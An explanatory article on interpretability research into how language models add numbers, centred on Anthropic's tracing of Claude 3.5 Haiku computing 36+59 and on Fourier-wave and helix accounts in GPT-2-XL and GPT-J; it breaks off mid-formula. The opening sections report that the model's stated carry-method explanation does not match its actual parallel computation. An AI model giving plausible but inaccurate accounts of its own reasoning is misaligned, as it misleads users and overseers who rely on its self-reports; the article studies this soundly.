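# How language models do mental arithmetic and how they say they do it

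## What Claude was asked, what it answered, and how its internals were read

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company Anthropic announced in October 2024, is a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of what happens inside the model, and one of their cases was addition. They asked it for 36+59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. They then asked, briefly, how it got that. The reply began "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", and gave 3+5+1=9 for the tens and 95 as the result.

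Any primary-school teacher would accept this explanation. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also traced the computation behind the 95, and it does not look much like column addition. The model uses parallel paths, one of which estimates roughly how large the sum is while another determines its last digit. The example raises the questions of how a program built to predict text can add numbers, and whether what it writes about its own workings is any evidence of how it works.

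Anthropic retired the model from its developer platform on 19 February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. Requests to the model there now fail, so nobody can repeat the exchange there.

### The carry method

The reply describes the carry method, the procedure most people learn at school. Write 36 above 59 so that the ones and the tens line up. Add the ones: 6+9=15. Write down the 5 and carry the ten into the next column as a 1. Add the tens together with the carried 1: 3+5+1=9. The digits now read 95. It works because the sum splits by place value:

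36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

The order of the steps matters because the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, and someone who forgets the carry gets 85. Researchers can therefore check the model's reply against its internals. If the model did add this way, they should find something that represents the carried 1, depends on the 6 and the 9, and feeds into a sum of the 3 and the 5.

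### A right sum, a valid method, a true account

We can check by arithmetic that 95 is the right sum and that the method the reply describes gives right sums, since the carry method works for any pair of whole numbers. But we can't check by arithmetic whether the model used that method to get 95 here.

If a pupil copies 95 from a neighbour and recites the carrying procedure when the teacher asks how they got it, the answer is right and the method is valid, but the account is false. Another pupil who carries properly but takes 6+9 to be 14 gets the wrong answer, 94, but gives a true account if she describes exactly what she did.

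With people, we usually infer the third answer from the first two. This is generally safe, because someone who can recite the procedure probably learned to add that way. The inference is much weaker for a language model. Its training text contains many worked sums with explanations, so it could have learned to produce such explanations without ever adding that way. To find out which method the model used, we have to look at its computation, and that takes some knowledge of how the model works.

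### From the question to the answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and predicts the next token. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that the network runs once from the input text to a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Each such run is a forward pass. The program then picks a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95 as a single token, so it must have both digits by the end of one forward pass, whereas the sentence about carrying took many passes. For a language model, mental arithmetic means calculating within forward passes, without writing any steps before the answer.

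Within a pass, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector goes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes something and adds it on. Leaving out some technical details, the update at layer *l* is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the running vector at one token position and a and f are the contributions of the two parts of the layer. The running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it and do not overwrite it, it works as a kind of shared memory, in the comparison that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses: a result that one layer stores there is available to the layers after it.

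The term a(l) comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Suppose the prompt is "36+59=". The network predicts the answer at the last position, the equals sign, where the vector initially contains no information about 36 or 59. Attention brings that information over. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention uses information from the current position and earlier ones, while the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") uses only the current position. The MLP layer, which produces f(l), is a large bank of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the residual stream and responds more or less strongly to the result. Once attention has brought both numbers to the equals sign, the MLP layers there can combine them.

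Anthropic trained Claude on text and did not equip it with mathematical algorithms, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the research. Training adjusted the network's connections until its predictions improved, and any arithmetic it does came from that process. The design does not rule out carrying. Layers run one after another, so an early layer could in principle add the ones, a middle layer could pass on the carry and a later one could finish the tens, but researchers have to observe the network to find out whether this happens.

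### Explaining afterwards and working beforehand

The model wrote its answer, 95, before it began its explanation, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer.

A chain of thought, in which a model writes its working before its answer, differs from an explanation given afterward because each written token becomes input to the next forward pass. If the model writes "6+9=15, carry the 1" before giving a total, it can use the carried 1 in later passes. The same model could therefore carry when it writes out its steps but not when it answers directly, and a description that is true of one process would be false of the other. Written steps may also fail to match the computation, but they can affect the answer, which an explanation written afterward cannot do.

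An after-the-fact explanation may still be right. When the model writes about its sum, attention can reach back to the positions where the calculation took place, and the vectors there still hold some of the intermediate results. A self-report (anything a model outputs about its own states or processes, true or not) might therefore draw on the process itself. But the model could produce the same sentence more easily by taking 36, 59 and 95 from the visible text and writing what people usually write.

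### Features and the replacement model

The residual stream is a list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers can't interpret it by reading it directly. Looking at single neurons helps only somewhat, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This seems to be partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activity that respond to some interpretable property, such as a number ending in 6.

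In *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies the study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to imitate the MLP layers of the original model. Each unit in this network, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs from that layer onward. The training penalises deviation from the original outputs and having many features active at once. The second penalty tends to make the features interpretable, since only a few can be used for any one token. Replacing the original neurons with these features produces a replacement model, an approximate copy whose steps a person can try to read. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

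The copy is rough. Its features leave a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so they miss a fair amount of the original's activity. For each prompt they want to study, the researchers correct the copy by adding terms, known as error nodes, for whatever the features missed and by reusing the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy reproduces the original's outputs on that prompt exactly, but it may still reach them by different steps.

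Feature names are another weak point because they are human judgements, typically based on texts on which the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues report that they misread several arithmetic features this way. They thought one detected sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Addition is easier to check than most subjects because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activated a feature. There is no complete list of inputs to test for a feature labelled "refusal" or "unknown person".

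### Attribution graphs

The researchers use the patched copy to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The weight of each arrow is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning with the default settings removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by roughly 20 per cent.

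In a simple non-arithmetic example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and correctly gave Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. Another connection runs directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas. No one could have told from the output alone that the model used both paths.

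A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the copy. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved to a position but not why the model fetched it from where it did. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph therefore missed how the model had picked out 1945, which was the interesting part. This is probably a smaller problem for 36+59, where both numbers have to reach the equals sign. By default, the graph also omits features that matter because they are inactive, and its error nodes are unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

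### Interventions and probes

The researchers test a graph by intervening on the original model. They change an internal activation and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento. This is hard to explain unless the model uses the state as a step toward the answer.

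These interventions are much stronger evidence than the graph alone, but they are coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often pushing them to the negative of their normal value, a state the model would not reach by itself. Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic because the technique holds part of the network fixed during the test, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. A successful intervention shows that a group of features makes a difference on that prompt, but not how much else contributes.

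Much of the other research on arithmetic in language models relies on probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. For addition, one might record the residual stream on thousands of sums, train a probe to tell from those vectors whether a sum involves a carry, and test it on new sums. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how such studies built up a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, and they warn against concluding too much from its presence. A probe that detects the carry shows that the vectors contain enough information to work it out, but the model may never use that information. The probe may even be doing some of the arithmetic itself, since anything with access to the 6 and the 9 can find out that they add up to more than 9. A probe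 alone cannot settle which method the model used, so the natural next test is to intervene on the same information.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the addition mainly with the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", but worded the question differently in the conversation. If the model added differently in the two settings, the graph for the bare prompt would not be evidence against the model's explanation. So they computed a second graph, for the 95 in the conversation, and found the same set of features.

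## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Much of the computation for "calc: 36+59=" seems to happen at the equals sign, the last token. In the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues computed, features on earlier tokens often matter only in the early layers, while features on the last token matter throughout the layers. Attention therefore seems to bring the two numbers to the last token in the early layers.

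The prompt includes the prefix "calc:" because Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, which adds much better with it. Claude does not need the prefix. It gets all of these sums right, compared with 98.6 per cent for the small model, so Claude's method has to work for any pair of numbers in the range.

### Operand plots

For prompts of this form, a feature's activity at the equals sign depends only on the two numbers being added, a and b. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums with a and b from 0 to 99, using a 100 by 100 grid with one point per sum. They call this an operand plot, because the numbers in a sum are its operands. The plot fully describes what the feature responds to on sums of this kind.

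Put a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one. The shape then shows what the feature depends on:

- Vertical stripes mean that only a matters. A feature for "a is in the fifties" is one band ten points wide. A feature for "b ends in 9" is a set of ten thin horizontal lines, ten points apart.
- Diagonal stripes mean that the sum matters, since a+b stays the same along a line that falls from upper left to lower right. "The sum is near 92" is a single diagonal band, and "the sum ends in 5" is a series of parallel diagonals at 5, 15, 25 and so on.
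- A grid of separate dots means that the last digits of both numbers matter. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 has a dot at 6+9, 16+9, 6+19, 36+59 and so on.
- A single patch means that the rough size of both numbers matters. "Something near 36 plus something near 60" is a blob around the point (36, 60).

Every feature active on 36+59 has a shape that includes the point (36, 59), but most of these shapes include many other points. The band for "near 92" also contains 40+52, and the grid for 6 and 9 also contains 16+9.

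The operand plot covers a feature's inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues draw two more plots. An output weight plot shows how strongly the feature directly promotes each number from 0 to 99 as the answer. An embedding weight plot shows how strongly each number token feeds the feature. A feature's inputs and outputs can follow different patterns. For example, the operand plot of the feature for 6 and 9 is a grid, but the feature promotes every answer that ends in 5.

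### From the two numbers to 95

The computation starts with features that describe each number separately, one for its last digit, one for its exact value and one for its rough size. The researchers label the rough-size feature for 36 "~30". These labels are approximate. For example, the "ends in 6" feature is active on many tokens that end in the digit 6, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it also responds to "six" and to "June", the sixth month.

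At the equals sign, this information activates what the researchers call "add" features. One represents "add something ending in 9", and another represents "add something near 57". Each depends on only one of the two numbers, so the model hasn't added them yet.

The model starts combining the numbers with lookup-table features, each of which responds to a combination of inputs and promotes the matching property of the sum. The most important one here, "_6 + _9", is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. It amounts to one entry in the single-digit addition table, which Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorised, as many people do. A cruder lookup feature responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60.

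The lookup features then feed sum features. "_6 + _9" feeds "the sum ends in 5", and the less precise lookup feature feeds "the sum is near 92". A sum feature doesn't distinguish between the pairs of numbers that can activate it, so "the sum ends in 5" is active for 47+48 and 20+15 as well as for 36+59.

| Stage | Ones-digit path | Magnitude path |
|---|---|---|
| Each number separately | ends in 6; ends in 9 | about 30; about 59; also the exact numbers |
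| Lookup | _6 + _9 | near 36 + near 60 |
| Sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

The magnitude path has two routes, which the table combines in one column. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a low-precision route, which works from the rough size of the two numbers, from a moderate-precision route, which works from the numbers themselves. The boundary between them is not sharp, because feature widths vary within each route. Lindsey and colleagues' shorter account describes only a single low-precision pathway. Together, the two routes produce a fairly good estimate of the sum.

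The feature labels don't add up exactly. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 should give a sum near 96, but the next feature is labeled "near 92". Each label gives only the rough location of a band or patch, so a difference of a few units is unremarkable.

The model then combines the estimate and the last digit to get 95. Every feature that affects the output raises the scores of some possible answers. The "ends in 5" feature raises 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and the "near 92" feature raises a run of neighbouring numbers. Both raise 95. The researchers call this constructive interference, the term for waves that strengthen each other where their peaks coincide. Just before the output, another feature contains both pieces of information and represents sums ending in 95. It also raises the scores of 195 and 295, which is why the researchers inspect effects on all numbers up to 999.

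The estimate has to be off by less than five to pick out the right sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Here the estimate is 92, which is three away from 95 and seven away from 85. This scheme doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

The real graph is less orderly than the table. Many features also affect the output directly, bypassing the next stage. For example, "_6 + _9" by itself makes answers ending in 5 more likely, and the low-precision features make answers in their range more likely. One feature promotes numbers starting with 9, and another promotes numbers starting with 95. A feature for "simple numbers" promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Lindsey and colleagues call a large share of the active features boring. These features indicate that the prompt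 is about mathematics, or make it likely that the next token is a number. Claude couldn't answer without them, but they don't help to explain why it answers 95 and not 85.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues prove that a simpler design, with one feature that reads both numbers and responds whenever their sum ends in 5, cannot work in a single step.

A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the inputs come straight from the two numbers. Then a contributes some amount u(a), b contributes some amount v(b), and the total is

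z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where c is a constant. Training can choose any value it likes for u(1), u(2) and so on. The one restriction is that the contribution of a cannot depend on what b is.

Now try to build a feature for "the sum is 5". It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. The two totals together are

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c

and the same terms in a different order give

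u(1) + v(3) + c + u(2) + v(4) + c = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

So z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4). Let the threshold be zero, since c can absorb any other value. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is then also active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6, so it does not detect a sum of 5.

For example, if c = 0, u(1) = 2, u(2) = −1, v(3) = 2 and v(4) = −1, then the totals for 1+4 and 2+3 are both 1, as they should be. The total for 2+4 is −2, so the feature correctly stays off. But the total for 1+3 is 4, so the feature responds most strongly to a pair it should ignore. Choosing other values only moves this error to another pair.

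Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. On an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a small square, and if two opposite corners are active, at least one of the other two must be too. A thin diagonal line therefore can't arise in one step. A feature could detect in one step that the sum is at least 5 if each number contributed its own size, but it would then be active on every larger sum too.

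The grid of "_6 + _9" doesn't have this problem. If two corners of a rectangle are the dots 36+59 and 16+9, the other two are 36+9 and 16+59, which also combine a 6 with a 9 and so belong to the same grid. A roughly rectangular patch, such as the one for "near 36 plus near 60", is possible for a similar reason. One step can produce dots and patches, and a second step can combine them into diagonals. For example, "ends in 5" can take input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and the other digit pairs whose sums end in 5, and become active when any one of them is.

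This holds for the neurons of the original model as well as the features of the replacement model, because both apply a threshold to a sum of inputs. The extra step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the replacement model. But the proof does not show what kind of intermediate step a model uses. The researchers found by inspection that Claude's resembles an addition table.

### Whether 36+59 is typical

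An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and a model could in principle handle 36+59 in some way of its own. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections between features that stay the same whatever the prompt is. Each feature writes one set of directions into the residual stream and reads another direction from it. The overlap between what one feature writes and what a later one reads is fixed, and they call it a virtual weight:

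V(s, t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes in the layers before t) · (the vector that t reads)

A large virtual weight can be meaningless, because millions of features share one residual stream and many pairs overlap by accident, even though the two features are never active together. The researchers therefore kept only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections among these features make sense given the operand plots of the two features they link, and together they form a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Add features connect to lookup features, which connect to sum features. The features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and similar ones.

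So 36+59 seems to be an ordinary case. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in the 18-layer model, but they were less precise, which the researchers think may be why that model makes more mistakes. They also report that almost no feature in either model represents the full solution until the very last layers. They describe the method as several heuristics, each only partly informative, and contrast it with "a coherent procedural program". The carry method would be such a program, with a definite result after each step.

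### Suppressing parts of the circuit

The virtual weights and the graph both come from the replacement model. To test the circuit in Claude itself, Ameisen and colleagues set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal activity and measured the effect on the later groups and on the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakens the whole ones-digit path ("_6 + _9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95") but leaves the magnitude path, including "near 92", mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakens the low-precision lookup features and "near 92", while the ones-digit path does not change.

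Together, these two results are the best evidence that the paths are separate. If only the digit experiment had worked, there could have been a single calculation in which the digits were easier to disrupt. But a single calculation makes it harder to explain why each half can fail without the other. Suppressing features was almost certain to weaken the ones directly after them, but the effects further along and the change in the answer could have turned out differently.

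With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently outputs 98, and with "ends in 9" suppressed, it outputs 91. Both answers are still in the nineties, but their last digits are harder to explain. The model might have used the 9 twice in the first case, since 9+9 ends in 8, but using the 6 twice in the second case would give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues point out this mismatch and warn against reading much into such numerology.

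Both wrong answers are within four of the right one, so the model still got the approximate size of the sum right but not the last digit, which fits the circuit well. Nobody has explained why the digits were 8 and 1. Part of the difficulty may be that setting a feature to minus its normal value is different from removing it. The negative value could act on later layers as evidence against a 6, and there is no reason to expect that to produce a meaningful sum.

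Suppressing the lookup feature "_6 + _9" instead spreads Claude's probabilities over a range of about 5. This is roughly what one would expect if the magnitude path were working alone, and the range is narrow enough for the last digit to determine the answer. Reversing the "ends in 95" feature spreads the answer over a wider band, which the researchers suggest may come from the "near 92" features.

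The "ends in 6" feature is supposed to affect the answer largely through "_6 + _9". If that were its only route, suppressing either feature should have much the same effect. But suppressing "ends in 6" gives a confident 98, while suppressing "_6 + _9" spreads the probability over several answers. Perhaps other lookup features become active when "ends in 6" is suppressed and supply a final digit of their own. The graph would not show them because they are inactive on the normal prompt.

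The strength of the interventions also indicates that the explanation is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to push features below zero to change an answer, because switching them off is not enough. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism. If so, other parts of the network were also passing on information about the 6, and the intervention had to outweigh it.

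### The same features outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature is active on many texts that contain no sums. When they looked into these cases, they often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5 that came from adding a 6 and a 9.

One of the texts is a scanned table of astronomical measurements, full of scanning errors. Each row gives the start and end of a period. The periods in the preceding rows last 38 to 39 minutes, and the current one starts at minute 6. The feature is active where the model has to predict the minute the period ends, and the model predicts 45. The text has no plus sign and doesn't give 39 as a duration, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of the earlier rows.

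Another is a table of business costs in which the last complete entry is $26,880 and the next is $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues say the column rises by $8,970 each time, but the last two steps are $8,940. Either way, the rise is about $9,000, which takes the thousands from 26 to 35, so the 6 presumably comes from the 26 and the 9 from the rise.

The researchers studied a third kind of text more closely: citations of journal articles. One of them refers to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year of publication. *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959+36 is 1995. Only the 36 is in the citation, so the 1959 has to come from the model's training.

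The graph for this prediction contains five features that the researchers recognised from plain sums. They combine with two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0. This split looks similar to the one in 36+59, because the first group could supply a rough size and the second could supply a last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested this case on Claude. Suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the answer, but it changed the later sum and output features enough to alter the prediction. They then replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

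This result is more convincing than the 98 from the earlier experiment, where the researchers only removed something and had to interpret the result. Here they inserted a particular feature, and the last digit changed to the one its label implies. The feature also plays the same part in a sentence about polymer chemistry, so it is unlikely that it only recognises sums of a familiar form. It remains unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and how it identifies the numbers to add, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

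In all these cases the sum is also the answer. Often, though, a sum is only an intermediate step, and a feature that promotes it as the next token could cause an error. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of computer code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. According to the graph, the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9 by default, which would be wrong here. But the model also has features that represent the type of expression, and when these indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 4+5 features also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

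The model can therefore use the same lookup features in different calculations, and the context determines what happens to their result. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive of a general strategy. That wording seems about right, since the graph covers one prompt and they describe no intervention for it like the one on the journal year.

### How much weight the tracing can bear

Addition suits this method unusually well, but the diagram still shows only some of the features in an incomplete copy of the model, which has a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The researchers chose the active features they found most noteworthy. They deliberately did not measure how much of Claude's behaviour these features would reproduce on their own, because the selection leaves out boring features that the model needs.

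Each box in the diagram stands for a group of features with related roles. The researchers also formed these groups by hand, after finding that no automatic method gave them the distinctions they needed. With enough freedom in the grouping, one could make a messy graph look like a neat circuit. That is less likely here because Lindsey and colleagues say they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and because the operand plots leave much less room for interpretation than sample texts do.

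The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. According to an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, freezing them makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so each arrow has a well-defined weight. The interventions on 36+59 also kept the patterns fixed, so they would not have shown any effect that changing the 6 might normally have on what the model attends to.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the behaviour of the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate test on the 18-layer model, they made the same small changes in the copy and in the original. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.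 These growing differences matter for addition too, because the route from a last digit to the final answer has several stages.

The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, including addition, so the clarity of this circuit also doesn't show that the rest of the model is as easy to understand.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that features may not be the only way to divide up the computation, or the simplest. They suspect that some of their less interpretable features are by-products of a periodic pattern in how the model represents numbers. Other work starts from that pattern. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, for example, describes a model that represents numbers on circles and adds them by solving several smaller problems in parallel.

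## How other language models represent and add numbers

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, but several developers publish their models' full weights, so anyone can run probes and interventions on those models. Two papers from 2024 proposed the main accounts of how these models add. In one, models represent numbers as sets of waves. In the other, they use a large collection of simple rules in single neurons. Later work extended the wave account, which now covers part of the rules too. Neither paper describes an addition table like Claude's. These models may add differently from Claude, or researchers may have described similar mechanisms in different terms.

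### Numbers as waves

A network could store a number as a position along a line, with larger numbers further along. The models in this section seem to do this to some extent, but they also store numbers as waves. A wave with period T rises and falls as the number n increases, and returns to the same value every T numbers. Two such waves,

cos(360° · n/T) and sin(360° · n/T)

give n a position on a circle, at the angle 360° · n/T. With period 10, each step up by one is a turn of 36°, so ten steps complete the circle and 6, 36 and 96 all land on the same point. The angle gives the last digit and says nothing about size. With period 2, all even numbers sit at one point and all odd numbers at the opposite one. With period 100, each step is only 3.6°, and the angle shows roughly where a number lies between 0 and 99.

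Researchers call these waves Fourier features, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who built complicated functions by adding simple waves. The shorter a wave's period, the higher its frequency.

### Estimates and remainders in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found such waves in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. They first trained it further on questions like "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. Then they read an answer from the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to estimate the sum first and refine it later.

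They also looked at what each attention and MLP layer contributed to the scores of the possible answers. For 15+93, some layers mostly raised the scores of numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by some small number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. When the researchers split these contributions into waves, the short waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five largest waves in the final scores are enough to produce a peak at 108.

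To check that the model needs the waves, they filtered out either the long or the short ones from the outputs of attention layers, MLP layers or both, and measured accuracy on the test sums:

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit this account. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, it got the size about right, missing by less than 6. Similarly, suppressing a last-digit feature in Claude left its answer within four of the correct answer, 95.

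Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers estimate the size of the sum while attention layers work out the remainders. The table supports the claim about MLP layers better than the claim about attention layers. Removing short waves from attention layers alone lowers accuracy by 21 points, but removing them from both kinds of layer lowers it by 73, so the MLP layers must also supply much of the remainder information.

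The waves come from ordinary training on text. When the researchers trained the same network on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, showed no prominent short waves and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when the researchers gave it the pre-trained model's starting vectors for number tokens and kept them fixed.

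Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not trained further, after giving each model four worked examples in the prompt. Most of these models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, as were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers could not examine the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they take these errors as a sign that both models use Fourier features too. The errors are fairly weak evidence of this, because forgetting to carry a 1 also produces an answer that is off by ten.

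### The helix

The waves describe how the model represents a number, but not how it adds two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an explanation for three models of similar size. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

They started with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. Across the numbers 0 to 360, they found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found that, for numbers below 100, the direction in which the vectors vary most is close to a straight line in the number itself. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase: as the number goes up, its position turns and also climbs. With several circles sharing one line, the formula is

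helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where 2π is a full turn of 360°. The brackets contain nine values, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that converts them into a full residual-stream vector. One of the nine does no work for whole numbers, since sin(2πa/2) is always zero.

The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because it showed up strongly and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The period of 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared when they analysed 361. They acknowledge this weakness in the initial analysis and rely on the interventions to show that the model uses the period of 2.

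If the model reads numbers from a helix when it adds 20 and 59, replacing its vector for 20 with the helix formula's vector for 36 should push its answer towards 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on 100 pairs of sums and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the model's own vector for the new number raised the score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A nine-dimensional summary that assumes no particular shape raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number by 3.09. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so most of what matters for addition is in the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which suggests that the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

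The helix works less well outside addition and subtraction. The summary that assumes no shape did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably represent some information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

### Adding with a clock

If each number is an angle, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, as one might move a clock hand forward by some number of hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. The idea goes back to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 used it to explain how very small networks learn addition that wraps around after a fixed number. For 36+59 the four circles give:

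| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, modulo 360° | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

If the angles were exact, the circle for period 100 would be enough, since 342° divided by 3.6° is 95. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away from 95 on that circle, so a small error would give the wrong number. They are 36° away on the circle for period 10 and on the opposite side of the circle for period 2. The circle for period 100 is still useful for separating 95 from numbers like 85 and 45, which share its position on the other two circles. As in Claude, a rough position and a precise remainder together identify the answer, and no step carries a 1.

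Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The line fitted closely, with an R² of 0.997, but for answers below 100 this method got fewer than 20 per cent right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

The numbers 95 and 195 are at the same point on each of the four circles. Since two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, the model needs something else to distinguish answers that differ by 100. It might use the line in the helix. The researchers also found that many neurons promote answers with a period of 200, and suggest that these neurons may serve this purpose.

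In GPT-J, each step happens in a roughly identifiable range of layers. A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Just 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of what all the heads contribute to the addition, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95 per cent of what the MLPs contribute.

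The weak spot is the addition of the angles. A network that has only the sines and cosines can add two angles x and y with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

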